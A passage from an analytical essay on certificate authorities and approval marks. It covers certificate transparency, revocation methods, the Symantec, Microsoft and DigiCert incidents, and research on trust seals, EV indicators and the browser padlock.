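4. The browser looks for timestamps from at least two logs, and Chrome and Safari reject a certificate without them.
5. Programs called monitors read new entries and alert domain owners to certificates in their names.
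6. The owner compares each alert with the certificates it ordered and asks the CA to revoke any it does not recognise.

The logs are append-only. Each log regularly signs a hash of all its entries so far. If an operator later deleted or altered an entry, the log would no longer match the hashes that monitors had already saved.

Chrome began enforcing the logging requirement in 2018. An interception like the one at MCS would now fail in Chrome because the firewall's improvised certificates would lack timestamps. An attacker could obtain timestamps by logging the false certificates, but doing so would make them public. Chrome cannot automatically block a false certificate that has been logged, because it cannot tell whether the real owner wanted it.

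Fina issued its first certificate for 1.1.1.1 on 18 February 2024, and no one reported a problem for more than 18 months. On 1 September 2025 someone posted about a suspicious certificate on the technology forum Hacker News. Cloudflare then received two reports through its channel for security researchers, but staff misjudged both. On 3 September, Zhang's *Incident Report* (2025) alerted Mozilla's public mailing list to three certificates that were still valid, and this time Cloudflare's team responded. Microsoft blocked the certificates that evening, and Fina had revoked the last of them by the next morning.

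Cloudflare was as well placed as any company to catch these certificates, because it operates certificate logs and runs a monitor that warns customers about certificates they did not order. It gave three reasons for missing them. The monitor sent no alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. So many legitimate certificates are issued for Cloudflare's own names that staff could not review the alerts by hand, and the company had not built adequate filters. It had also left alerts off for some of its domains because they were so noisy.

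Even this late discovery involved luck, because most DNS software does not require proof of logging and would have accepted the certificates if Fina had never logged them. Perincic later disclosed that 33 valid Fina certificates of a type used in payment services were not in the logs. Microsoft started giving Windows a list of recognised logs for checking proof of logging only in June 2025 (Microsoft, 2025).

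Within about a day of people starting to look, contributors to the mailing list had also found Fina certificates for private network addresses, names with spaces and names with no valid ending. These too had been open to public inspection. Hurst had warned in an earlier post on Unmitigated Risk that oversight of the logs depends on a small community of volunteers.

### Name constraints and CAA records

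Two other tools limit what an approver may sign, so they act before a false certificate can do harm. One is a name constraint, a field in a CA's certificate that lists the names the CA may or may not vouch for. The parent CA writes it, and the software that checks the certificate chain enforces it. MCS had already promised to keep to its own domains, so CNNIC only had to write that limit into MCS's certificate. Chrome would then have rejected the google.com certificate even without its special list, and so would any other browser that enforced name constraints. After the incident, An Yin listed adding this function among CNNIC's plans, which suggests that CNNIC's system had not supported it.

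A browser maker can also constrain a root in its own software. After the ANSSI case, Mozilla limited the French government's roots to .fr and twelve other endings for French overseas territories. It considered limiting CNNIC's roots to .cn and .china before choosing the cut-off date. But a constraint in Firefox doesn't protect people who use another company's browser.

A constraint that mentions only domains leaves IP addresses unrestricted. Limiting Fina to .hr, Croatia's top-level domain, would therefore have stopped the 1.1.1.1 certificates only if the constraint had also excluded IP addresses.

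Only some CAs use name constraints, mainly because the constraints suit some CAs much better than others. A company's internal CA or a government's can list its domains in advance, but a commercial CA that sells to anyone would need a constraint permitting nearly every domain. Older software that could not process the field also made constraints risky to deploy. Mozilla's rules allowed disclosure and audit as an alternative, which suited parent CAs whose subordinate CAs wanted freedom to grow. According to Hurst, browser makers that discuss restricting particular CAs face political consequences and the objection that they are punishing CAs for offences not yet committed.

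Certification Authority Authorization (CAA) records let a domain's owner name the CAs permitted to issue certificates for it. Browsers sensibly leave the checking to the CAs, because a record lists the CAs the owner authorises today, while a certificate may come from a CA that the owner used last month and has since dropped.

CAA works well when a fraudster tries to deceive a careful CA. It would not have stopped MCS, whose firewall signed certificates automatically without checking any record. Cloudflare could not have used it to protect 1.1.1.1 either, because CAs must check CAA records for domain names but not for IP addresses. Publishing a record is voluntary, and large organisations have some reason to hesitate. They must first find out which CAs their departments and hosting companies use. If they leave one out of the record, that CA will refuse to renew their certificates, which can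 take a working site offline.

### The most lenient list

CNNIC added MCS to the approvers that browsers accepted without telling the browser makers, while Microsoft knowingly kept Fina on a list that its customers rarely look at. Neither the people whose software would have accepted the certificates nor the companies named in them had any say in these decisions.

A website's owner is in a weaker position than a user, who can at least switch browsers. The owner is exposed to every CA on any list that any of the site's visitors uses. If Chrome accepts 60 organisations and another program accepts those 60 and 60 more, an attacker who wants to impersonate the site to that program's users has 120 organisations to try. Chrome's stricter standards protect only its own users. Cloudflare could not itself remove Fina from Windows, so it had to write to Microsoft and wait.

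Hurst found that Fina had about 201 unexpired certificates, less than 0.00002% of the total. Fina's reach, like DigiNotar's, did not depend on its size, so continuing to trust it exposed Windows software in general for the sake of very few certificates. Microsoft's rules require a CA to offer "broad value" to Windows customers and the internet community, and Hurst argues that Fina plainly did not.

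There are reasons to keep small national CAs in root stores. They support letting Fina vouch for Croatian sites, but they do not explain why it should be able to vouch for Cloudflare, and a name constraint could separate the two. When Mozilla's community debated CNNIC's place in Firefox, years before the MCS incident, Princeton CITP's *Mozilla Debates Whether to Trust Chinese CA* asked whether the country with the most internet users deserved at least one trusted CA. A root store that kept only the biggest companies would leave the rest of the world dependent on a handful of firms, most of them American. Removing Fina would also force its customers to replace certificates they had bought in good faith.

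Browser makers may also find it harder to remove certificate authorities from their root stores. Fina is on the European Union's list of providers approved to issue a special class of website certificate. Hurst objects that revised EU rules oblige browsers to recognise such providers whatever the browser makers think of their security. As of September 2025, browser makers were negotiating to keep that recognition separate from the ordinary root store.

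Companies already have an incentive to keep long lists of trusted CAs. A company that removes a CA hears at once from customers whose websites have stopped working. Keeping a careless CA does no harm in most years, and when it does, most of the harm falls on people who have never heard of that CA.

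## Withdrawing approval: Symantec, Microsoft and DigiCert

When a CA revokes a certificate, the copy on the web server still has a valid signature and a future expiry date, so a browser will keep accepting it until it receives notice of the revocation from another source. Removing a whole CA is technically simpler, because the browser maker only has to ship an update, but every site that uses the CA must then get its certificates elsewhere. These difficulties largely explain why withdrawals so often come late.

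### How a browser learns of a revocation

The oldest method is a revocation list. The CA regularly publishes a signed list of the serial numbers of all the unexpired certificates it has revoked. A browser can download the list from an address given in the certificate, check the signature and date, and look for the certificate's serial number. APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), an essay from the internet registry for Asia and the Pacific, reproduces a list from Let's Encrypt, the web's largest CA by volume. It held about 1,560 serial numbers on 22 April 2026, and the next list was due on 1 May. A browser that kept its copy until then could have accepted a newly revoked certificate for nine days.

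Revocation lists also grow large, and anyone checking a single certificate has to download the whole list. Let's Encrypt (2022) calculated that if it had to revoke all 200 million of its certificates at once, the list would exceed 8 gigabytes.

With an online status check, the browser instead sends the CA a single serial number and gets a short signed reply. DigiNotar's status server worked this way. The visitor has to wait for the CA's server to answer, and in early 2025 Let's Encrypt was handling 340 billion of these queries a month. The CA also learns which internet address is visiting which site, and when. Fox-IT could count DigiNotar's victims in Iran only because of this leak, but normally it gives CAs a log of people's browsing. The reply can also be out of date, as one that APNIC reproduces was valid for a week.

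A website can spare its visitors the query by fetching the signed reply itself and attaching it to the certificate. This is called stapling. A thief who sets up a server with a stolen certificate will leave the reply off, so stapling stops the thief only if the certificate contains an instruction to reject it when no reply is attached, and the browser follows that instruction.

Most software that makes online checks carries on if no reply arrives. If browsers refused to connect without a reply, an outage at one CA's status server would take all its customers' sites offline, and an attacker could cause such an outage by flooding the server with traffic. Even a small formatting mistake in a reply can break connections. In November 2025, Microsoft PKI Services, which runs Microsoft's CA, sent status replies with fractions of a second in the time fields, and some clients dropped their connections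 as a result.

Carrying on when the status query gets no answer is also a problem. To use a stolen certificate, an attacker usually has to sit somewhere on the network between the victim and the real site, and from there can often block the query. The check then fails in exactly the situation it was meant for, while still delaying honest visitors and reducing their privacy. Chrome gave up online checks in 2012.

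Chrome now relies on a list of revoked certificates that Google compiles from the CAs' own lists and sends to every copy of the browser. Because the list is already on the machine, an attacker on the network can't easily interfere with the check during a visit. To keep the list small, Google reportedly leaves out revocations it considers unimportant. APNIC counted 1,081 entries, though one reader put the figure at about 64,000. The owner of a small site has little reason to expect revoking its certificate to have any effect in Chrome. Mozilla has tried to include every revocation by compressing the data, and in one trial it reduced 6.7 gigabytes of certificate numbers to a 1.3-megabyte filter.

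### Symantec's removal, 2017–2018

In January 2017 someone posted on Mozilla's public mailing list about questionable certificates from Symantec, an American security company that sold certificates under names including VeriSign, Thawte, GeoTrust and RapidSSL. Several were for domains whose owners had never asked for them (Böck, 2017, *Google plans to distrust all current Symantec certificates*). According to Tom's Hardware's *Google To Distrust Symantec Certificates*, the Chrome team started with 127 faulty certificates and, after two months of questions, put the number at 30,000 or more.

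The number grew because Symantec had let several outside organisations issue certificates without proper oversight. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) adds that Symantec had known of security deficiencies at these organisations for some time, and that the case followed a separate incident in 2015. CNNIC had made much the same mistake with MCS, but that case involved only one company and lasted a few days.

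By Google's figures, Symantec's brands accounted for more than 30% of the web's valid certificates in early 2015. If Chrome had rejected them all at once, its users would have seen warnings on a large part of the web, nearly all of them on legitimate sites.

Google's first plan, in March 2017, was to shorten the validity that Chrome would accept. Fordham University's *Google slaps Symantec for sloppy certs, slow show of SNAFUs* (2017) reproduces the steps, from 33 months in Chrome 59 down to nine months in Chrome 64. Symantec's extended validation certificates would also lose their special status for at least a year. Symantec "strongly" objected, as CircleID (2017) reported the same day. The two companies and other CAs argued about it in public until the end of July, when they arrived at a slower but more drastic plan. Symantec would stop running its own certificate system, and it soon agreed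 to sell the business to a competitor, DigiCert. Google published this timetable:

| Planned date | What would happen |
|---|---|
| October 2017 | Chrome 62 starts to warn web developers about affected certificates |
| 1 December 2017 | DigiCert takes over issuing; Chrome will not accept anything the old system issues after this date |
| April 2018 | Chrome 66 rejects Symantec certificates issued before 1 June 2016 |
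| October 2018 | Chrome 70 rejects the remainder, apart from a few from independently run and audited subordinates |

Chrome first dropped the Symantec certificates issued before 1 June 2016 because outsiders had the least chance of checking them. After the 2015 incident, Google had required Symantec to enter all its new certificates in the public logs from that date. Even a site owner who bought a certificate from the old system in late 2017 had to replace it within a year. In April 2018, Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018) was still explaining how owners could check whether their sites were about to break.

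### Did size buy leniency?

The most direct comparison is with CNNIC. Mozilla's cut-off for new CNNIC certificates came 12 days after Google discovered the problem. Symantec's failures were larger and had lasted longer, yet its old system could keep issuing certificates for more than ten months after the posting that exposed them. Symantec's size seems to be the only plausible explanation for the difference.

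The case of Entrust, a much smaller CA, complicates this. In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new Entrust certificates that November, citing a pattern of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. One of the incidents behind the decision began with misplaced text in Entrust's practice statement, which put more than 6,000 certificates in breach of the rules. Yet Chrome went on accepting every Entrust certificate logged before the cut-off until it expired, which could be more than a year later. Google's plan for Symantec allowed about 15 months between the agreement and the rejection of the last old certificate, so Entrust's customers had at least as much time as Symantec's and did not have to replace any certificates early.

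Symantec posed a different danger from Entrust, though, because it could not show that many of its certificates had gone to the right people. Entrust's offences were mostly formal errors and a reluctance to revoke certificates, so its old certificates were probably safe to keep. Symantec still received more lenient treatment relative to the risk to users.

Symantec's size mainly gave its customers more time. The company still lost its place in the business, and a cutoff nine months after discovery would have been short notice for a third of the web. The incentive is worrying, though, because a CA that expects a long, negotiated exit has less to fear from careless work than one that Mozilla can cut off in under two weeks. Once a CA is that large, the browser maker has no good way to change this.

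By 2024 browser makers had at least closed the backdating loophole that had worried Mozilla in CNNIC's case. Chrome's cut-off for Entrust used timestamps from the public logs, which Entrust did not control.

### Microsoft's typing error, 2025

Microsoft's CA issues certificates mainly for the company's own cloud services. In July 2024 the CA's staff reformatted the tables in its practice statement and mistakenly wrote that certificates with one common type of key did not have a setting called keyEncipherment, which lets the key encrypt other keys. The certificates had always had this setting, and most of the services using them needed it.

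Under the CA/Browser Forum's rules, a certificate that departs from its CA's practice statement counts as misissued, and the CA has five days to revoke it. An outside researcher reported on 25 April 2025 that certificates from Microsoft PKI Services did not match its practice statement, four days after Microsoft had replaced the faulty statement. By then Microsoft had issued 100,322,979 certificates under the old one, and 75,361,465 had not yet expired. Microsoft did not revoke them within five days, and on 9 May it opened a public report on that failure.

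The obstacle was the size of the revocation lists. Let's Encrypt's estimate implies 40 bytes per entry, so 75 million entries would take up about 3 gigabytes. Microsoft, which divides its certificates among several subordinate CAs, expected lists of more than 600 megabytes each. Some client programs could not have processed lists that large, and others would have timed out and refused to connect, even to sites whose certificates were fine. Microsoft therefore proposed revoking the certificates in weekly batches from 28 May to 15 November and tried to keep every list below 10 megabytes. The Chrome team pointed out that another CA had a 99-megabyte list and said it knew of no specific problems with that list, but one of Microsoft's own services reported problems when a list reached only 5 megabytes.

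Revoking the subordinate CAs that had signed the certificates would have been much quicker, since it required only a handful of entries. Microsoft could centrally renew more than 99% of the certificates, but it had no spare subordinate CAs that older devices would accept, and getting some meant negotiating a contract with another CA. It could also have split its lists into smaller parts, as many CAs do. Microsoft had known about this weakness since it began issuing certificates, but it only started work on splitting the lists in November 2024.

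By about 22 August, Microsoft had revoked 7.6 million of the certificates. Another 36.9 million had expired first, and 26.6 million remained. One contributor to the public discussion calculated that Microsoft's weekly plan would revoke 15 million in total and leave 56 million to expire. A second contributor questioned the order of the batches. More than 90% of the certificates were no longer in use, because customers had deleted or replaced them, and he saw no point in revoking certificates a week before they expired when some 4.5 million active ones were left. The batches also caused errors, and in June Microsoft PKI Services revoked 25,000 certificates with the wrong reason code.

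### Whether anyone benefited

A participant in the discussion compared the exercise to recalling washing machines because of a typo in the manual. A recall would have made sense if the typo had affected safety or the machines had a defect.

This is plainly right about the direct effect. Attackers gained nothing from the mistake, so revoking the certificates made no user safer. The extra entries made revocation lists longer for everyone who downloads them and left less room for revocations that mattered. Let's Encrypt had reasoned the same way in 2021, when it found that about 185 million certificates were valid for one second longer than the 90 days they should have been. It decided not to revoke them, and it stayed in the root stores.

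Defenders of the rule have two replies. The first is that a CA should not judge the seriousness of its own mistakes, since it will nearly always find them harmless. Entrust's troubles show that this worry is not just theoretical. The second, which I think is better, is that the attempt to revoke exposed a real weakness, whether or not anyone cared about the typo. If the subordinate CAs had instead issued 75 million certificates through a flaw that attackers could use, Microsoft would have had the same oversized lists and lack of spares, and users would have been in danger for months.

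That is an argument for rehearsing mass revocation, though, and CAs can rehearse without revoking millions of sound certificates. From December 2025, the CA/Browser Forum's rules require each CA to state that it has a plan for mass revocation, and CAs must test their plans every year.

### A customer goes to court, 2024

DigiCert's problem in July 2024 was more serious, although it looked just as trivial. DigiCert customers could prove they controlled a domain by creating a DNS record whose name contained a random value from DigiCert. The name was supposed to begin with an underscore, but the software on one of DigiCert's systems had sometimes left it out.

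A contributor to the public incident report explained that the underscore protects companies that let strangers create subdomains under the company's own domain. Some of these companies block names that begin with an underscore so that nobody can use one to request a certificate. Without the underscore, a stranger could have registered the random value as an ordinary subdomain and perhaps obtained a certificate for the company's domain. DigiCert had told the public that the underscore kept the random value from accidentally matching a real subdomain, but such a match was practically impossible anyway.

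Rowley reports in *DigiCert*, the company's account of the incident, that 83,267 certificates and 6,807 customers were affected. Some of the certificates had probably been validated correctly, but DigiCert's records did not show which validations had included the underscore, so it had to revoke them all. The rules required it to do so within 24 hours because the fault concerned proof of domain control.

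Many customers could not replace their certificates that fast. Rowley mentions healthcare, telecommunications networks and cloud services among those that faced interruptions. At least one customer obtained a temporary restraining order that barred DigiCert from revoking. The Chrome team had already written that it had no authority to grant exceptions to the rules, though it acknowledged that other root stores allowed some delays in exceptional circumstances. DigiCert then asked the browser makers what would count as exceptional. The revocation ran about five days late. Microsoft PKI Services, in a list of earlier cases, attributes the delay to the court order, but Rowley had already been asking for more time on behalf of customers who had not sued.

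Contributors to the discussion asked how a customer could sue after signing an agreement that allowed revocation. Courts grant such temporary orders to prevent damage while they establish the facts, and a company whose service is about to go down can describe that damage precisely. The people a false certificate might have deceived had no lawyer representing them, and most could not have known that the case concerned them.

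### Stolen publisher certificates and deleted roots, 2026

In April 2026, DigiCert dealt with a theft of extended validation code-signing certificates. Code signing ties a program to the company that published it. Malware signed with an extended validation certificate can get past SmartScreen, the Windows filter that warns about unfamiliar downloads.

On 2 April an attacker contacted DigiCert's support staff through the customer chat and sent a ZIP file that appeared to be a screenshot. It contained a program disguised as a screensaver. According to SANS, a security training institute, security software blocked four attempts, but the fifth infected a support analyst's computer. DigiCert found that infection the next day but did not find a second infected computer until 14 April. A correction in Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file* (2026) attributes the delay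 to the lack of monitoring software on the second computer.

Support analysts could view a customer's account as the customer saw it. They could not place orders in this view, but they could see the initialization codes for certificates that DigiCert had approved but not yet delivered. According to SecurityWeek's *DigiCert Revokes Certificates After Support Portal Hack*, a code and an approved order were enough to collect the certificate. The attacker used this access to collect certificates meant for customers who had passed their identity checks. Since June 2023 the CA/Browser Forum has required publishers to keep their signing keys in secure hardware. This protects a key from theft after delivery, but does little if the wrong person receives the certificate.

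The attacker obtained 27 certificates and used some of them to sign malware that steals cryptocurrency. Outsiders who had found the malware reported 11 of the certificates, and DigiCert's investigators found the other 16. DigiCert said it was lucky that one researcher had kept pressing its support team, which led to the discovery of the second computer. By 17 April it had revoked all 27 certificates and, as a precaution, another 33 because it could not confirm that the customers controlled them.

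DigiCert revoked each certificate within 24 hours of discovering the problem and backdated the revocation to the day of issue. The backdating matters because Windows can continue to accept a program signed before its certificate's revocation date. But this did not help anyone who had installed the malware in the two weeks before the discovery.

The opposite mistake followed on 30 April, when Microsoft released an update to Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, that identified two genuine DigiCert root certificates as a Trojan horse. On some computers Defender removed them from the root store. heise online's *After malware attack* reports that those computers could no longer connect securely to websites with DigiCert certificates. Microsoft corrected the update, and Hanspal (2026) told DigiCert's customers in *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged DigiCert root certificates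 as malware* that Defender should restore the roots automatically.

heise online found both DigiCert roots still on Microsoft's official list, and nobody at Microsoft had decided to distrust DigiCert. Symantec's removal had taken months of public argument and a timetable, but an antivirus update removed DigiCert's roots from the affected machines without notice. A root store therefore depends on any program with permission to edit it, and a scanner that looks for bad approvals can itself cause a common-mode failure.

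Whether to withdraw a certificate at once or investigate first depends on the expected harm of each choice. Let p be the chance that a certificate is bad, h the harm that a bad one does each day, and B the harm from withdrawing a good one. Waiting t days to investigate has an expected harm of p × h × t, and withdrawing at once has an expected harm of (1 − p) × B. For the 33 doubtful publisher certificates, h was the harm from malware that Windows might accept, and B was the trouble of ordering a new certificate, so DigiCert was right to revoke them even if most were good. For a root, B includes the harm to every site and program that depends on it, so immediate removal needs very strong evidence. There was such evidence against DigiNotar, but Defender had only a faulty detection rule.

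### Short lifetimes instead of revocation

One response to unreliable revocation is to make certificates expire sooner. For this reason, the maximum lifetime was cut to 200 days in 2026 and will fall to 47 in 2029. Google's Adam Langley argued some 15 years ago, in a passage that APNIC quotes, that certificates should last only a few days. The CA would then revoke a certificate by not renewing it. An attacker cannot block an expiry date, and the browser can read it without a list or query.

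A certificate that is compromised at a random moment has on average half its life left. If revocation fails, an attacker can therefore use a 200-day certificate for about 100 days and a 47-day certificate for about 24. APNIC doubts that this is much of an improvement, because attackers now act in minutes or hours. DigiNotar's false Google certificate supports this doubt. The intruder obtained it on 10 July 2011, and the mass interception ran from 4 August to 29 August. A 47-day certificate would have expired on 26 August, preventing only the last three days of interception. A seven-day certificate would have expired before the interception began, unless the intruder had managed to postdate it.

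The planned limits help more with forgotten certificates. Microsoft found that three quarters of its 75 million certificates could have had a 30-day lifetime, because customers had set up a service, used it briefly and deleted it. With shorter lifetimes, most of those would have expired long before anyone noticed the typing error, and the revocation lists would have been far smaller.

Shorter certificate lifetimes burden whoever has to renew. A site needs at least two certificates a year with a 200-day limit and eight with a 47-day limit. Suppose that one manual renewal in 100 goes wrong and takes a service offline. A company with 1,000 certificates would go from about 20 such failures a year to 80. It can avoid most of them by automating renewal, but old equipment and software that accepts only one particular certificate make this slow. Microsoft PKI Services planned a default lifetime of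 47 days from March 2026, with exceptions of up to 200 days. Even though Microsoft controls both the CA and the cloud, the service expected customers responsible for about 35% of its certificates to need another six to 18 months to adapt.

Sites also depend more on their CA being available. A three-day outage hardly matters to the holder of a 200-day certificate, but it could take down many sites whose certificates last a week. Automatic renewal repeats only the checks that the CA made the first time. It will catch a domain that has changed hands, but a CA with a faulty check will renew a bad certificate every 47 days until someone notices. Anyone who sets expiry rules for AI components also has to decide what a renewal should check again.

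## Trust seals and browser padlocks: what approval marks do to users' care

Most people encounter an approver only through a mark on a screen, such as a padlock beside a web address or the word "verified" in a catalogue. How they respond affects m, the risk ratio's term for the chance that a bad component gets past users' own checks. They may not notice the mark, which leaves m unchanged. They may notice it and assume the approver promised more than it did. Or they may skip checks they would otherwise have made. Researchers have good evidence that people overlook and misread marks, but little on whether marks make people skip checks.

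### Why bad websites wanted TRUSTe's seal

In the 2000s a website could pay an organisation called TRUSTe for a privacy seal to show on its registration and checkout pages. Microsoft and eBay both displayed it. The Harvard researcher Benjamin Edelman asked in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (2009) whether sites with the seal were safer than sites without it.

Neither shoppers nor TRUSTe could easily see how a site behaved after someone signed up, so Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites with robots. (Edelman disclosed being on its advisory board.) The robots gave each web form its own email address and counted the messages each address received. They also installed each site's programs on separate virtual computers and scanned for spyware. Edelman matched the results for about half a million of the most visited sites against the membership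 lists of TRUSTe and a competitor, BBBOnLine.

| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In these data, 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have treated the seal as a mild warning.

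TRUSTe's members tended to run complicated sites, which have more ways to fail automated tests than simple pages do. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, and sites with the seal were still more likely to be bad. The effect also remained after he allowed for popularity and type of domain. BBBOnLine's better record is less certain. At the general rate, about seven of its 287 sites would have been bad. Three were, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

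Economists call this adverse selection, which means that an offer attracts the customers it should keep out, as when bad drivers buy the most car insurance. A well-known shop gains little from a seal because people already trust it, while a site with something to hide may gain a lot. TRUSTe's seal was also easy to get, because TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own accounts of their practices and its rules did not restrict spyware or the volume of email. One member, Maxmoolah.com, offered "free" gifts, and a test address given to it received 485 emails a week. TRUSTe reported only two revocations in its first ten years and decided that none of 3,416 complaints received since January 2003 required any member to change anything.

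The sites themselves paid the fee, which was up to $7,999 a year. In a blog post, *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman points out that such certifiers are paid for each certificate and "get nothing for rejecting an applicant". BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely and required them to belong to a local branch of the Better Business Bureau. It had a backlog, issued only 631 privacy certificates, and eventually closed the programme to new applicants.

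Edelman suggests that sites can keep paying for a worthless seal because some shoppers are slow to learn that it is worthless, so later members benefit from the reputation of respectable early ones. TRUSTe's history fits this explanation. None of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's tests, but 1.8% of 1,467 were in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. (The last figure is below 5.4% because it covers all members, including little-visited ones.) Edelman had to judge past members by their later behaviour, so some of the early ones may have been better or worse than they look.

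TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and tended to be too quick to call sites untrustworthy. It added that two of the four sites Edelman had singled out were no longer members and that a third had been on its list because of a database error. Removing those three would leave 47 bad sites out of 921, or 5.1%, which is still about double the rate elsewhere. TRUSTe's point about privacy is fairer, since a site could keep every promise TRUSTe asked of it and still send its customers large amounts of email. But visitors saw a seal with "trust" in its name, and TRUSTe's terms, which few of them had probably read, forbade them to rely on it.

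### What security seals failed to detect

Some companies sell a narrower kind of seal, which a website displays as long as it passes their daily or weekly scans for security holes. *Clubbing Seals* (Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues, 2014) examined ten of these services and found 8,302 websites using them, more than a third of which were shops.

The researchers built a web shop with twelve planted flaws and signed it up with the eight services that would accept it. The best service found five of the eleven flaws it claimed to look for. Two found none because they only listed open ports and looked for certain files, as the researchers saw in the shop's server logs. Half of the services missed a textbook SQL injection flaw, which lets a visitor send commands to the site's database.

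The team also asked 1,000 sealed sites for permission to attack them, and nine agreed. With one working day per site, the researchers found serious flaws in seven. Four of the nine sites were shops, and at three of these the researchers could order goods at prices they chose. Nine volunteers are a poor sample, though owners who agree to an attack are probably not the most careless. At another shop, the apostrophe in the word "don't" in the researchers' email caused a database error, which exposed a flaw before any test began.

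Van Goethem and colleagues paired 2,238 sealed sites with unsealed ones of the same kind and similar popularity, and looked for visible precautions such as protected cookies. Most measures showed no clear difference. Sealed sites did better on one and worse on two, including the use of tokens that stop other sites from submitting forms in a visitor's name, which 6.4% of sealed sites used, compared with 11.9% of unsealed ones. The comparison can't show whether sellers neglected what the scanner didn't test because they had bought a seal, or were careless to begin with.

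When a site failed its scan and did not fix the problem in time, most services made the seal invisible, so shoppers saw the same page as on a site that had never bought one. An attacker who knew where to look could tell when a seal disappeared, which hinted that the site had a known vulnerability, or reappeared, which hinted that the site had just fixed one. Over two months, the researchers saw such changes on 333 sites.

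Both seal studies measured websites. They show that relying on a seal would often have been a mistake, but they did not measure how many shoppers did so. The seal services' advertising quotes customers who claim 5% to 20% more sales with a seal, which is at best weak evidence that shoppers noticed the seals.

### The company name that few people noticed

Google makes Chrome, so it could measure users' behaviour directly. A site pays extra for an extended validation (EV) certificate and waits days or weeks while the certificate authority investigates. In return, Chrome used to show the company's legal name beside the address.

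In January 2019, Thompson, Shelton and colleagues compared two groups, each made up of 1% of users of Chrome's standard version (*The Web's Identity Crisis*, 2019). One group saw the name as usual, while Chrome hid it from the other and showed only the padlock. Each group had millions of people, and the researchers analysed two weeks of data.

Hiding the name made almost no difference. Both groups submitted about 43 forms per 100 page loads on EV sites. Users accepted Chrome's offer to fill in their card details 55.5% of the time with the name and 55.9% without it, and the margin of error rules out a drop of much more than one percentage point. They stayed on the pages as long without the name and downloaded as much. They opened the panel behind the indicator more often when the name was there, on 0.25% of page loads against 0.02%, but seldom used anything in it. Some may have clicked the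 indicator by accident because the name made it a bigger target.

The same team showed a login page to 1,242 people in the United States and Britain. Some saw the wrong country code next to the company's name, as might happen if a fraudster registered a company of the same name abroad. No more than 8% of any group mentioned it.

The browser experiment simulated a fake site that was perfect except for its missing company name. Thompson and colleagues did not test a site with an obviously wrong address, where a missing name might make users look again, and they couldn't tell whether anyone had typed a throwaway password. Still, this is the best available evidence that users can fail to notice a mark. A mark they don't notice doesn't make them careless, but it doesn't protect them either, and the site owner has paid for an investigation that visitors ignore.

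### The padlock that people read too widely

Many more people noticed the padlock than noticed trust seals. The padlock means only that the connection is encrypted and that the site's certificate is valid for its address.

In *It builds trust with the customers*, Von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark surveyed 1,880 American Chrome users about an unfamiliar online shop. At the end, they showed everyone a padlock and asked what it meant, allowing several answers. While 70% chose a secure connection, 74% chose a secure website and 51% said it was safe to enter data. Only 11% expected a secure connection and nothing else.

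Google cited that last figure on the Chromium Blog when it replaced Chrome's padlock in 2023 with a neutral icon that resembles a pair of sliders. It described the 11% as those who "correctly understood the precise meaning", and added that nearly all phishing sites now use encrypted connections. Thurrott, a technology news site, quotes a further passage in which Google notes that the FBI and others warn against taking the lock as a sign of safety.

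The 11% figure understates what users knew. Another 59% knew that the padlock concerned the connection but believed it guaranteed other things as well. Explaining encryption to them wouldn't have helped much, because their mistakes were about those other things.

Did the misreading change what people were willing to do? Each participant saw the shop with a padlock, with the new icon or with no icon, and said whether they would probably go on with an order:

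| Icon beside the address | Would continue |
|---|---|
| Padlock | 74% |
| Sliders | 53% |
| None | 50% |

Some of the 24-point gap must be alarm at a missing padlock rather than trust created by one, because people had seen padlocks on nearly every site for years. The participants were also only saying what they would do, based on a picture of a shop, and the researchers had just asked them to think about security. Fewer than half of those who saw the padlock mentioned it when they explained their ratings.

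In the padlock group, 88% of people who mentioned the padlock but misunderstood it thought the shop seemed trustworthy, compared with 75% of those who mentioned and understood it. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues then showed everyone the panel behind the icon, which described the connection as secure but gave no information about the shop's honesty. Among people in the sliders version who had complained that the padlock was missing, the share willing to order rose from 21% to 78%, so the written assurance about the connection also reassured them about the shop.

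### Do people stop checking?

A researcher can show that a mark makes people stop checking only by showing that they skipped a check they would otherwise have made. Ma, Reynolds and colleagues came close to showing this in *The Impact of Secure Transport Protocols on Phishing Efficacy* (2019). With a university's permission, they sent a fake security warning to 266 of its IT staff. Half the links began with "https" and half with "http".

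Of the people who opened the email, 72% clicked the link in the https version and 60% in the http version. The proportions who then typed in a password were closer, at 58% and 56%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Only about 140 people were detected opening the email, roughly 70 per version, and the study would have needed about 240 per version to have a good chance of confirming a 12-point gap. The 12-point gap also arose at the click, before anyone's browser had displayed a padlock. If the gap is real, either the letters in the link or the way email programs handled the two versions caused it.

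Psychologists have studied a related habit for much longer in people who supervise machines. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, reports that automation complacency appears when people have several things to do at once. A pilot flying by hand while an automatic system monitors the engines will give the engines less attention, and may miss the system's failure. Complacency affects both experts and beginners, and simple practice doesn't cure it.

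This is a plausible explanation of how marks could reduce checking. A developer with a deadline and six packages to inspect will probably look hardest at the one nobody has approved. But the people in that research were monitoring a system as it ran, whereas a user typically sees a mark once, at installation. The review makes it more likely that marks reduce checking, but we can't use it to estimate by how much.

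Checking less can also be the right decision. Suppose a check costs $10 of someone's time and catches half of all bad components, and a bad component does $5,000 of damage. If 1% of components are bad, each check prevents $25 of expected damage, so it is worth making. If an approver cuts the share to 0.1%, a check prevents only $2.50, so a sensible user stops checking. That user now faces $5 of expected damage per component, compared with $25 plus the $10 check before. But if the mark is as empty as TRUSTe's, the share is still 1%, and the user who stops checking faces $50. Checking less is dangerous when approval doesn't mean fewer bad components, and users can rarely tell from the outside whether it does.

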